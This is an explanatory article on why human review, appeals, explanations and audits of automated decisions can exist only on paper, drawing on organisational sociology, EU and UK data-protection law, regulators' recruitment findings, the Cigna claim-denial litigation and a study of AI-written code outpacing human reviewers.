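# Oversight on paper: why human review, appeals, explanations and audits of automated decisions can exist without working

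## What it means for oversight to exist only on paper

Human oversight of automated decisions consists of arrangements for people to check and correct what a computer system decides about other people. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, welfare agencies to assess claims, and banks to grant credit. Laws and company policies often require a safeguard, such as human review of the output, a route of appeal, an explanation, a log, or an audit. Oversight exists only on paper, or is *nominal*, when a safeguard is formally in place but does not reduce the number or severity of wrong outcomes.

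In an invented but ordinary case, a woman applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor. The employer screens applicants with software it has bought. The employer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system on people, and the seller is the *provider*, the organisation that builds or supplies it. The woman spent two years running a depot abroad, but her job title there is not in the software's vocabulary. The software therefore treats those years as a gap in her CV, gives her a low score and puts her on the reject list. By the employer's own criteria, she should have had an interview.

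The earliest chance to catch this is *human review*, in which a person examines an automated output, before or after it takes effect, and may change it. Here, a recruiter goes through the reject list the evening before the emails go out. If he replaces a rejection with an invitation, that is an *override*. To do this, he needs *authority to change* the outcome, meaning both permission and a working way to use it. If he can add comments to the file but cannot move anyone off the list, he can review the case but not change its outcome.

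Once the email has been sent, the applicant has to start any correction herself. An *explanation* is information about why the system produced its output in her case. A reason such as "no recent supervisory experience" would let her see what went wrong, whereas "other candidates were a closer match" is too vague for her to answer. An *appeal* is a request that someone consider the decision afresh, and *contestability* is her practical ability to make that request and have it met. *Redress* is what she receives if she wins, which may be correction, restoration or compensation. An interview is of little use to her if the employer has already filled the post.

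Records and audits cover many cases at once. A *record*, or log, preserves the system's output and what the reviewer did with it, so that someone can reconstruct the decision later. In an *audit*, someone other than the system's operators examines the system, or the organisation using it, against stated criteria. Either could reveal that the software marks down everyone with a foreign job title. But a log corrects nothing until someone reads it and acts, and an auditor who compares only the scores of men and women will miss the problem with job titles.

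### Existing, operating, reducing harm

Someone who asks whether a hiring system "has human oversight" may want to know whether a safeguard exists, whether anybody carries it out, or whether it reduces harm. People often take an answer to one of these for an answer to all of them. In the warehouse case they come apart like this:

| Safeguard | It exists | Someone carries it out | It reduces harm |
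|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | The policy names a reviewer | The recruiter opens the rejected files | Fewer qualified people receive a rejection |
| Authority to change | The recruiter's role includes overrides | He makes them, and they take effect | Overrides correct more decisions than they spoil |
| Explanation | The email template has a field for reasons | The applicant receives a reason | She can spot the misread job title and say so |
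| Appeal | A web page describes the route | Applicants use it and staff answer | Wrong rejections become interviews in time |
| Record | The software writes a log | Somebody reads it | A pattern in the log leads to a repair |
| Audit | The employer hires an auditor | The auditor tests and reports | Employer or provider fixes the fault |

A policy document is enough to fill in the first column, and timestamps help fill in the second. The last column requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the safeguard. That comparison is harder to get, and few organisations have a reason to seek it.

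Suppose the recruiter approves 98 percent of the reject list unchanged. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that this figure fits a very good model and a purely ceremonial review equally well. They use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement, and they argue that a recorded review may be weak evidence that the organisation could have detected or stopped anything. Their paper is a perspective piece without new data, so it doesn't show how common such arrangements are, but the point about approval rates doesn't depend on data.

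### Two gaps between policy and effect

Sociologists described this pattern long before employers automated hiring. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain why organisations have so many formal policies and procedures when researchers kept finding that these governed daily work only loosely. They argued that the policies and procedures give an organisation legitimacy. Law, the professions and public opinion prescribe what a proper organisation looks like, and an organisation that adopts the prescribed elements gains resources and is more likely to survive, whether or not they improve its work. Using an accepted technique, they wrote, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence".

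General rules clash with the particular work an organisation does. Organisations cope by letting the work depart from the rules, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. Managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and give little attention to data on results. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Inspection becomes ceremonial, because a serious inspection would make the inconsistencies public. Meyer and Rowan do not think decoupling requires bad faith. Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is doing their job properly, which lets the organisation run, and Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent".

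Read that way, an employer that has never counted how many wrong rejections its recruiter catches need not be hiding anything. A count could only embarrass it, and nobody outside has asked for one. (The 1977 article is theory, illustrated mostly from schools and hospitals. It makes nominal review of hiring software unsurprising without showing that any particular review is nominal.)

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that scholars have focused on the gap between policy and practice, as when an employer promises a review but the recruiter never opens the files. They consider the gap between means and ends more common and more consequential. An example is a recruiter who opens every file and fills in every form, while just as many qualified people are rejected as before. They think this second gap matters more because outside pressure for accountability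 now pushes organisations to carry out their policies, even where it is hard to tell what the work achieves. They expect such organisations to become more complex internally, constantly reform themselves and divert resources from their core goals. An employer whose review catches nothing may add a second reviewer, a training module and a quarterly report on who has completed the training.

Enforcement can close a gap between policy and practice, but it does little for a gap between means and ends, because the employer already complies. Research also has to change. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), an article on corporate social responsibility, calls for researchers to move from asking whether companies implement their activities to asking what effect those activities have.

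An outside auditor may miss either gap. The best-known reason for doubt comes from Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, he described an explosion of auditing in the United Kingdom and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental, teaching and technology audits joined financial ones, and he traced it to political demands for accountability. He argued that a check can reassure the people who demanded it whether or not it improves the work. Procedures also leave better records than results do. An auditor of the warehouse employer can confirm in an afternoon that the policy is written, the reviewer is named and the log is complete, and sign off without learning whether the recruiter has ever rescued a good candidate.

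Power does not claim that every audit becomes a ritual. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), he argues that auditing does not inherently subvert value and may even enhance it. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he answers criticism of his original thesis with a model of how audit trails shape the organisations that keep them. Whether a given audit is a ritual therefore has to be checked case by case.

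### What an effective overseer needs

A reviewer's presence proves little about whether oversight is effective. One way to define effective oversight is to describe the person doing it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that oversight serves mainly to mitigate risk, and derives four conditions that the overseer must meet.

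*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to do something, such as a broken stop button. For software that ranks university applications, which is similar to the warehouse case, they think an overseer may have enough causal power if they can disregard the output and report problems to the provider.

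*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. This doesn't require perfect knowledge, but the recruiter does need some way to find out that the two-year gap was a job.

*Self-control* means that the person can decide on a course of action and follow through. Fear, exhaustion or boredom can take it away. For example, watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.

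*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to mitigate the risk. A recruiter whose bonus depends on finishing the list by six o'clock may meet the other three conditions and still approve everything without scrutiny.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together are enough to make a person morally responsible, so they define effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the recruiter could not have known about the job title, or could not have moved the applicant off the list, he was not an effective overseer, and his employer would also be wrong to blame him for the rejection.

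The conditions are better for diagnosing failed oversight than for certifying that oversight works. By the paper's definition, a person has enough epistemic access when they know enough to achieve their objectives, and the only convincing way to establish that is to see whether they catch errors.

The preprint *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system and to intervene when a risk calls for it. The paper, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, defines the effectiveness of oversight as the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". By that definition, the recruiter's diligence alone does not make oversight effective.

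Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for human oversight to work. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In *error detection*, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, the person must also leave good outputs alone, well enough that human and machine together do better than either would separately. They also extend oversight beyond the individual reviewer. Someone who looks at six months of rejections in aggregate might find the foreign job titles that a recruiter reviewing a single file would miss. They call the worst case an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

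The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes *meaningful* from *effective* oversight, terms that Sterz and colleagues treat as synonyms. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as meaningful when a person with the power and position to monitor the system in substance is actively involved and improves the quality of its decisions, rather than performing a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. It defines oversight as effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, above all by preventing or mitigating harm. The two definitions overlap considerably, since better decisions are themselves an outcome, and both exclude the recruiter who only clicks. However, the EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation, and the paper covers only oversight while a system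 is running, which excludes most of what happens after the rejection email.

### The case against requiring human oversight, and the case for it

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 policy documents from around the world, including statutes, official guidance, and court rulings and manuals on risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that a human keeps discretion over the result. Seven go further and require the human contribution to be "meaningful". Green has two objections to all of them.

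One problem is that people cannot do what oversight policies ask of them. Green cites research in which people discounted accurate algorithmic advice and relied on inaccurate advice, and in which experts fell into *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an output, or miss its errors, because a machine produced it. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people who would have been released based on their scores. The problem is structural. Agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making a prediction unaided.

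Green also objects that the requirement legitimises faulty systems. The Austrian employment service praised its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when the public grew worried. After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief had put the system's error rate at 96 percent. An agency in that position can cite a human in the loop as a reason to adopt the tool and later blame that person. Green thinks the blame would shift downwards even if review worked reliably, so this objection does not depend entirely on the one about human ability. He proposes that agencies instead justify an algorithm, and any human oversight of it, with evidence before they adopt it.

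Defenders of human review can use an evaluation that Green himself cites, in which staff overrode many of the errors made by a child-welfare screening algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Sterz and colleagues point to other cases of operators catching automated mistakes and call the research as a whole mixed.

A reviewer who misses most errors can still be better than none, provided he seldom overrides correct decisions. Call the share of wrong outputs that he overrides the *hit rate*, and the share of correct outputs that he overrides the *false-alarm rate*. Suppose software rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and a recruiter with a hit rate of 30 percent reviews the rejections. He reverses 30 of the wrongful ones. If his false-alarm rate is 2 percent, he also overturns 18 of the 900 correct rejections, so errors fall by 12. At 5 percent he overturns 45, and errors rise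 by 15. The review reduces errors only if his false-alarm rate is below about 3.3 percent. This count gives all errors equal weight, but an unnecessary interview takes an hour, while a wrongful rejection may deprive someone of a job. A fairly poor reviewer may therefore be worth having in hiring, but the same reviewer could do damage in a courtroom, where a mistaken override can put a person in jail.

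The remaining argument for a formal duty is that it gives courts and regulators something to enforce. If a rule requires a reviewer, a regulator can ask who the reviewer is and what he has the power to change. Green records that European data protection regulators already say a "token gesture" does not qualify. The argument is reasonable, but it rests more on how enforcement ought to work than on studies of how it has worked. It is also strongest against an employer whose recruiter never opens the files. If the recruiter opens every file but catches no mistakes, a regulator would need a standard for how well review must perform, and Green found no definition of "meaningful" oversight in any of the documents that require it.

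## How the presence of a human decides which legal safeguards apply

A recruiter who opens every file and catches no mistakes may still benefit his employer, because his presence can decide which law applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. If a human takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply. Twenty of the 41 policies that Green collected have a similar limit.

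If the warehouse employer lets its software send rejections unaided, it has to fit an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR, tell applicants what it is doing and pay someone to handle their objections. If a recruiter presses the button and the law counts this as a human decision, those duties no longer apply, though the rest of the GDPR does. The employer then has to decide how much of the recruiter's time to pay for. *Key findings*, part of a 2026 report by the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reading them at five minutes each would take one person about 833 hours, or five months of full-time work, while approving the software's list would take an afternoon. If the law treats both as human decisions, the cheapest way for an employer to avoid Article 22 is to have someone approve whatever the software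 recommends.

This can happen without any manager planning it, because the employer bought the software to save labour and careful review adds labour back. The applicant with the misread job title then gets no real review before the rejection and has no right under Article 22 to demand one afterwards.

### How European regulators and courts test the reviewer

In joint guidelines on Article 22, European data protection authorities warned that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes both phrases in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) but concedes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful.

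The test is harder to apply when one organisation produces the score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with the person. The Court was worried that people would otherwise be left without protection, because the agency could refuse to explain a decision it had not made and the lender would not know how the score had been calculated.

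According to a government letter in the papers of the Dutch Senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), a decision counts as automated if the outcome depends mainly on the score, even though a human takes the final step. By that reasoning, a hiring score that a recruiter almost always follows could be the decision, and the software's provider could be the one making it. That is an inference from a credit case, and the Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A high approval rate alone would not settle the matter, for the reason that Kasneci and Kasneci give.

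In advice published in October 2024, the Dutch regulator applied the judgment to public bodies that use software to select people for closer checks. It concluded that they may do this without a specific law if they have dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and staff then assess the case with meaningful human intervention (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). Whether the selection is lawful therefore depends partly on the quality of the review.

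In April 2023, months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's closure of several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown what those employees knew or were qualified to judge, and the drivers had no chance to give their side. It considered the human contribution little more than symbolic. In a parallel case, it ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to give drivers information about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used in automated decisions about their work. After these rulings, a company that relies on human review should expect to have to prove what its reviewers do.

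In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million over account deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The authority found that Uber had deactivated accounts without warning or human involvement, and that a computer had sometimes permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It plans to appeal.

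The Dutch regulator's draft guidance on meaningful human intervention, published for consultation, shows what kind of evidence a company might need. It consists mostly of questions, including whether the reviewer can take account of facts the software lacks, such as the dentist's appointment that made a warehouse worker clock in late, whether the screen offers only yes or no, and whether there is a daily quota. The regulator also describes a manager who sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never been told how to change anything in the system. It suggests that organisations count how often reviewers reject outputs and that they test reviewers by deliberately introducing misleading data. Such data are *seeded errors*, cases known to be wrong that an organisation places among real ones. They can show whether a reviewer catches mistakes, while most of the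 other questions concern the conditions for a good review.

The regulator set no pass mark and described the draft as a tool rather than a checklist. It also warned that questions about reviewers could distract from the larger question of whether anyone should be making the decision this way. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the final version in July 2025, confirmed that a decision with significant human intervention falls outside Article 22. Organisations can still avoid the article by adding a person, but they have to put more resources into that person's role than before.

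Other authorities have begun to ask the same questions about hiring. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* reports on a company that planned to score and rank CVs and told the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, that a human would always make the final decision. The AEPD issued a warning, a preventive step rather than a sanction, and said that the human must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion that the tool has not already determined. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

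Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. An organisation could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This would make it easier to automate decisions openly, but the article would still cover only solely automated decisions. Commentary on the Uber fine in August 2026 still quoted the original wording as the law in force.

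### What the UK regulator found in recruitment

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already made a change of this kind. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22A of the UK version has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *Introduction* to its recruitment report explains that the old article banned such decisions with exceptions, while the new provisions allow them on almost any lawful basis if the organisation applies safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

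The reform should give employers less reason to use a token human reviewer, because those that admit to automating their decisions no longer have to fit within one of three exceptions. But they still have to provide the safeguards, and it is too early to know how they will respond. The best evidence on their behaviour mostly predates the change.

That evidence comes from the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which is based on voluntary discussions with employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO contacted 37 employers, met 16 by video and corresponded with the other 21. Most thought their processes fell outside the rules on automated decisions because a hiring manager was involved. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making solely automated decisions, and all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

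These numbers do not measure how common the practice is across the economy, because the ICO deliberately approached employers that seemed likely to use automated tools. The ICO also did not study what happened to applicants, so it could not say how many candidates the tools had wrongly rejected. The exercise does show how employers came to misjudge their own processes. They typically told managers to review scores on a dashboard and select people by hand, but could not consistently show what stopped a manager with a large pile of applications from just following the scores.

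In one example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* chapter, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject them. A green candidate in the same process may get a thorough human assessment.

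So an employer can truthfully say that managers read applications, and can even show their careful notes, without having any evidence about the people most likely to need a review. An error that lowers a good candidate's ranking also makes it less likely that anyone will read her application. The warehouse applicant is in this position because a misread job title caused her low score.

The ICO applies the test to each decision at each stage. Its examples, several of them from the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* chapter, come out as follows:

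| What happens to the candidate | How the ICO classifies it |
|---|---|
| She answers "no" to a question about her right to work, and the tool rejects her | No automated decision: the tool enforces a fixed rule |
| She scores below the pass mark, and the tool emails a rejection | Solely automated decision |
| She passes but ranks low, and a manager rejects her without considering her application | Solely automated decision |
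| A recruiter weighs her score, answers and CV, and can decide either way | Meaningful human involvement |
| A manager rejects her after a face-to-face interview | Not solely automated |

The specialists who designed the scoring and the manager who chose the desired traits do not count as human involvement in the decision, because they did this work long before anyone applied and cannot change a particular outcome. The ICO's treatment of yes-or-no questions is more debatable. The ICO reasons that a tool enforcing a fixed rule does not evaluate anyone. But a candidate who misunderstands the question is rejected automatically with none of the Article 22C safeguards, and this may matter to her as much as a low score would.

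Mistaken confidence in human involvement also explains why safeguards were missing later in the process. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* chapter reports little evidence that candidates could make representations, obtain human intervention or contest decisions under the rules. Employers did not think those rules applied to them. Two offered human review of recruitment decisions, but as a general dispute procedure rather than a legal right. In one case study, an employer emailed candidates about their right to human intervention but had no method for handling requests. Some employers referred candidates to the software provider's privacy policy, although the employers were responsible for the decisions.

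The ICO also found that many employers had not fully assessed whether their tools produced biased outcomes, though a few reviewed this regularly. Not all had completed an impact assessment before they started, and many of the assessments the ICO read fell short of the legal minimum. It was often unclear which lawful basis an employer relied on. Many employers had ordinary procedures for challenging a recruitment decision, which the ICO considered a good starting point.

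### Review everyone, or admit to automating

The ICO lets employers either arrange meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate, or make solely automated decisions openly and apply the Article 22C safeguards. They may not review only the promising candidates and treat the rest as though someone had reviewed them too.

For the company with 10,000 applications, real human involvement means paying for something like those 833 hours, or using the tool on fewer people. Openly automating the decisions costs less at the start. The company has to tell each rejected candidate about the decision and have someone reconsider the cases of those who ask. Employers told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision, which suggests that reconsidering cases would cost little. But the ICO could not explain why so few did, and candidates who do not know that software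 rejected them have little reason to ask for a person to review the decision.

An openly automated rejection could serve the warehouse applicant better than one issued in the name of a recruiter who never read her file, because she would know she could ask for human review. A careful review before the rejection would be better still, provided the recruiter noticed the job title. The law lets the employer choose between these arrangements without finding out which corrects more mistakes.

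The details of the UK test are not yet settled. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that consultation on new draft guidance closed in May 2026 and that a statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account.

### California and Australia

California's privacy regulator has defined what counts as human involvement in a decision. Its regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until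 1 January 2027 to comply with duties that include giving people notice before use and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out.

The manager in the ICO's case would probably fail California's test for her red candidates. She has the authority and perhaps the knowledge, but she does not analyse their applications. The definition is clearer than "token gesture", but businesses still have the same incentive, because meeting the definition lets them avoid the duties. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, but the regulator dropped that wording in 2025.

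Australia kept a broader threshold. From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies that they use a computer program to make certain decisions, or to do something substantially and directly related to making them. According to Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026), a program can qualify when it is a key factor in a human's decision, so adding a recruiter would not remove the duty. The new duty is modest, though: it obliges the organisation to disclose the program, not to reconsider anybody's application. (New York City's hiring law has a threshold of its own, which depends on how much weight the employer gives to the tool's output.)

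### The AI Act's duty to make oversight possible

The strictest general requirements in the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is for, and Annex III of the Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* points out that a system may be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision, so having a human decide does not in itself release an organisation from its duties. The human role does matter to one exception, for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare material for a human assessment. But that exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so most software that scores applicants does not qualify.

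Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties come close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions of causal power and epistemic access. Separate provisions cover logs and a right to an explanation.

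In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), legal scholars Schwemer and Koivisto doubt that real overseers can meet the demands of Article 14, which they argue presumes "almost superhuman capacities". They ask what the benchmark for human involvement should be and suggest decision quality and error rates as candidates.

Employers do not have to meet these requirements yet. The requirements for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

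Even then, Article 14 will not require the overseer to catch any particular share of errors. An employer could train a recruiter well, give her full authority to reverse rejections, and still give her 10,000 files to review by Friday. A court might decide that the "support" Article 26 requires includes enough time to read them, but Article 26 sets no minimum time.

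## Whether reviewers have time to review

A recruiter who has to get through 10,000 files between Monday and Friday, with six productive hours a day, has just under 11 seconds for each. However well trained she is, she can't read them. An organisation can make the same calculation for any review before it begins, using two formulas:

seconds available per case = reviewers × productive seconds ÷ cases

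utilisation = arriving work ÷ capacity

*Capacity* is the working time the reviewers have. *Arriving work* is the number of new cases multiplied by the time one careful review takes.

Suppose an agency makes 12,000 automated decisions a day and employs five reviewers, each with six productive hours. Together they have 30 hours a day, or 9 seconds per decision. If a careful review takes six minutes, they can do 300 a day, which is 2.5 percent of the volume. Reviewing every decision would take 1,200 hours a day, 40 times what they have, so the agency would need 200 reviewers. Software that halved the time per review would raise coverage to only 5 percent.

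Six minutes is an assumption, and some decisions are simple enough to check faster. But an agency that relies on nine-second reviews should be able to explain why nine seconds is enough for its cases.

Waits can grow long even before utilisation reaches 100 percent, because cases don't arrive evenly. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision equals the average review time divided by (1 − utilisation). For reviews that average six minutes, that is 30 minutes at 80 percent utilisation, two hours at 95 percent and ten hours at 99 percent. A manager who keeps reviewers fully occupied should expect either long waits or hurried reviews.

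Once utilisation passes 1, the backlog grows as long as reviewers keep to the careful pace. In the example, it would grow by 11,700 cases a day. After a five-day week, 58,500 cases would be waiting, and the reviewers would need 195 working days to clear them even if no new ones arrived.

When reviewers have more cases than they can examine properly, organisations with deadlines usually reduce the time spent on each case. Reviewers may skim every file, approve cases in batches, or open only the ones the software flags. An agency that handles 12,000 cases a day can still record all of them as reviewed. If its reviewers instead choose 300 cases at random and examine only those properly, they will correct on average only 2.5 percent of the errors, even if they recognise every error they see.

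### Cigna's one-second reviews

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, faces a lawsuit over reviews that reportedly took about a second each. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it.

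In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal documents and interviews with former staff, that Cigna's doctors signed PxDx denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of review, whereas one minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which at the average speed is about 40 hours of work. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 denials took ten seconds. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared these cases.

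The documents suggest that cost was why nobody added more reviewers. Former executives said that a denial reviewed the usual way, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refused claim. If both estimates are right, reviewing those claims the usual way would have cost more than Cigna would have saved by refusing them. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's development, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more medical directors.

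Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. It declined to give ProPublica further details.

The reported figures measure how fast reviewers worked, not how many denials were wrong. Muney said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. If he is right, slower reviews would mostly have led to the same decisions. In at least one case, though, Cigna refused to pay for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency, and an independent doctor later judged the test medically necessary. That case is weak evidence about the other 300,000 denials.

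Policyholders sued Cigna in 2023. In their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that Cigna's doctors sign denials in batches, although its policies promise that a medical director will decide what is medically necessary. The complaint cites ProPublica for the 1.2-second average, so it is not independent evidence for that figure.

In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California partly granted Cigna's motion to dismiss. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let some of the plaintiffs go ahead with claims that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and violated California's unfair competition law. Cigna had argued that it met the plans' requirements because its doctors used the algorithm. Drozd rejected a reading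 that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because it conflicts with the plan's plain language.

He dismissed the claims for wrongful denial of benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he allowed them to amend their complaint. He also dismissed three plaintiffs whose insurance claims, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx. At this stage a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible claim, so the ruling contains no finding on what Cigna's doctors did. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied every allegation it did not expressly admit, and denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' insurance claims violated ERISA.

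The parties are still gathering evidence. According to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two remaining named plaintiffs proposed to file their brief for class certification on 29 October 2026. Certification would let them represent other policyholders. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut, where Cigna argued in 2024 that the suit rests on a "misleading" news article, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023).

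### When AI produces the work under review

Software companies now have the same problem with code. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed edits that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the program. AI tools let programmers write more pull requests without giving their colleagues more time to read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had roughly reached that goal, and total pull requests were 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median pull request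 had also grown from 35 to 61 lines, so the number of requests understates the extra reading.

The overloaded queue led first to a backlog and then to less human review. The time within which 90 percent of pull requests were finished rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours. It then fell, mainly because more requests bypassed substantive human review. For requests that still received a written human comment, the equivalent figure peaked near 114 hours and remained around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

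The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Some of those approvals may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so they are weaker evidence of skimming than an unopened file would be.

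Despite all this, the company's code did not visibly get worse. *Reverts*, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. After merging AI-written changes, developers were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers were also not simply approving AI-written code without checking it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-labelled requests drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first human review to completion.

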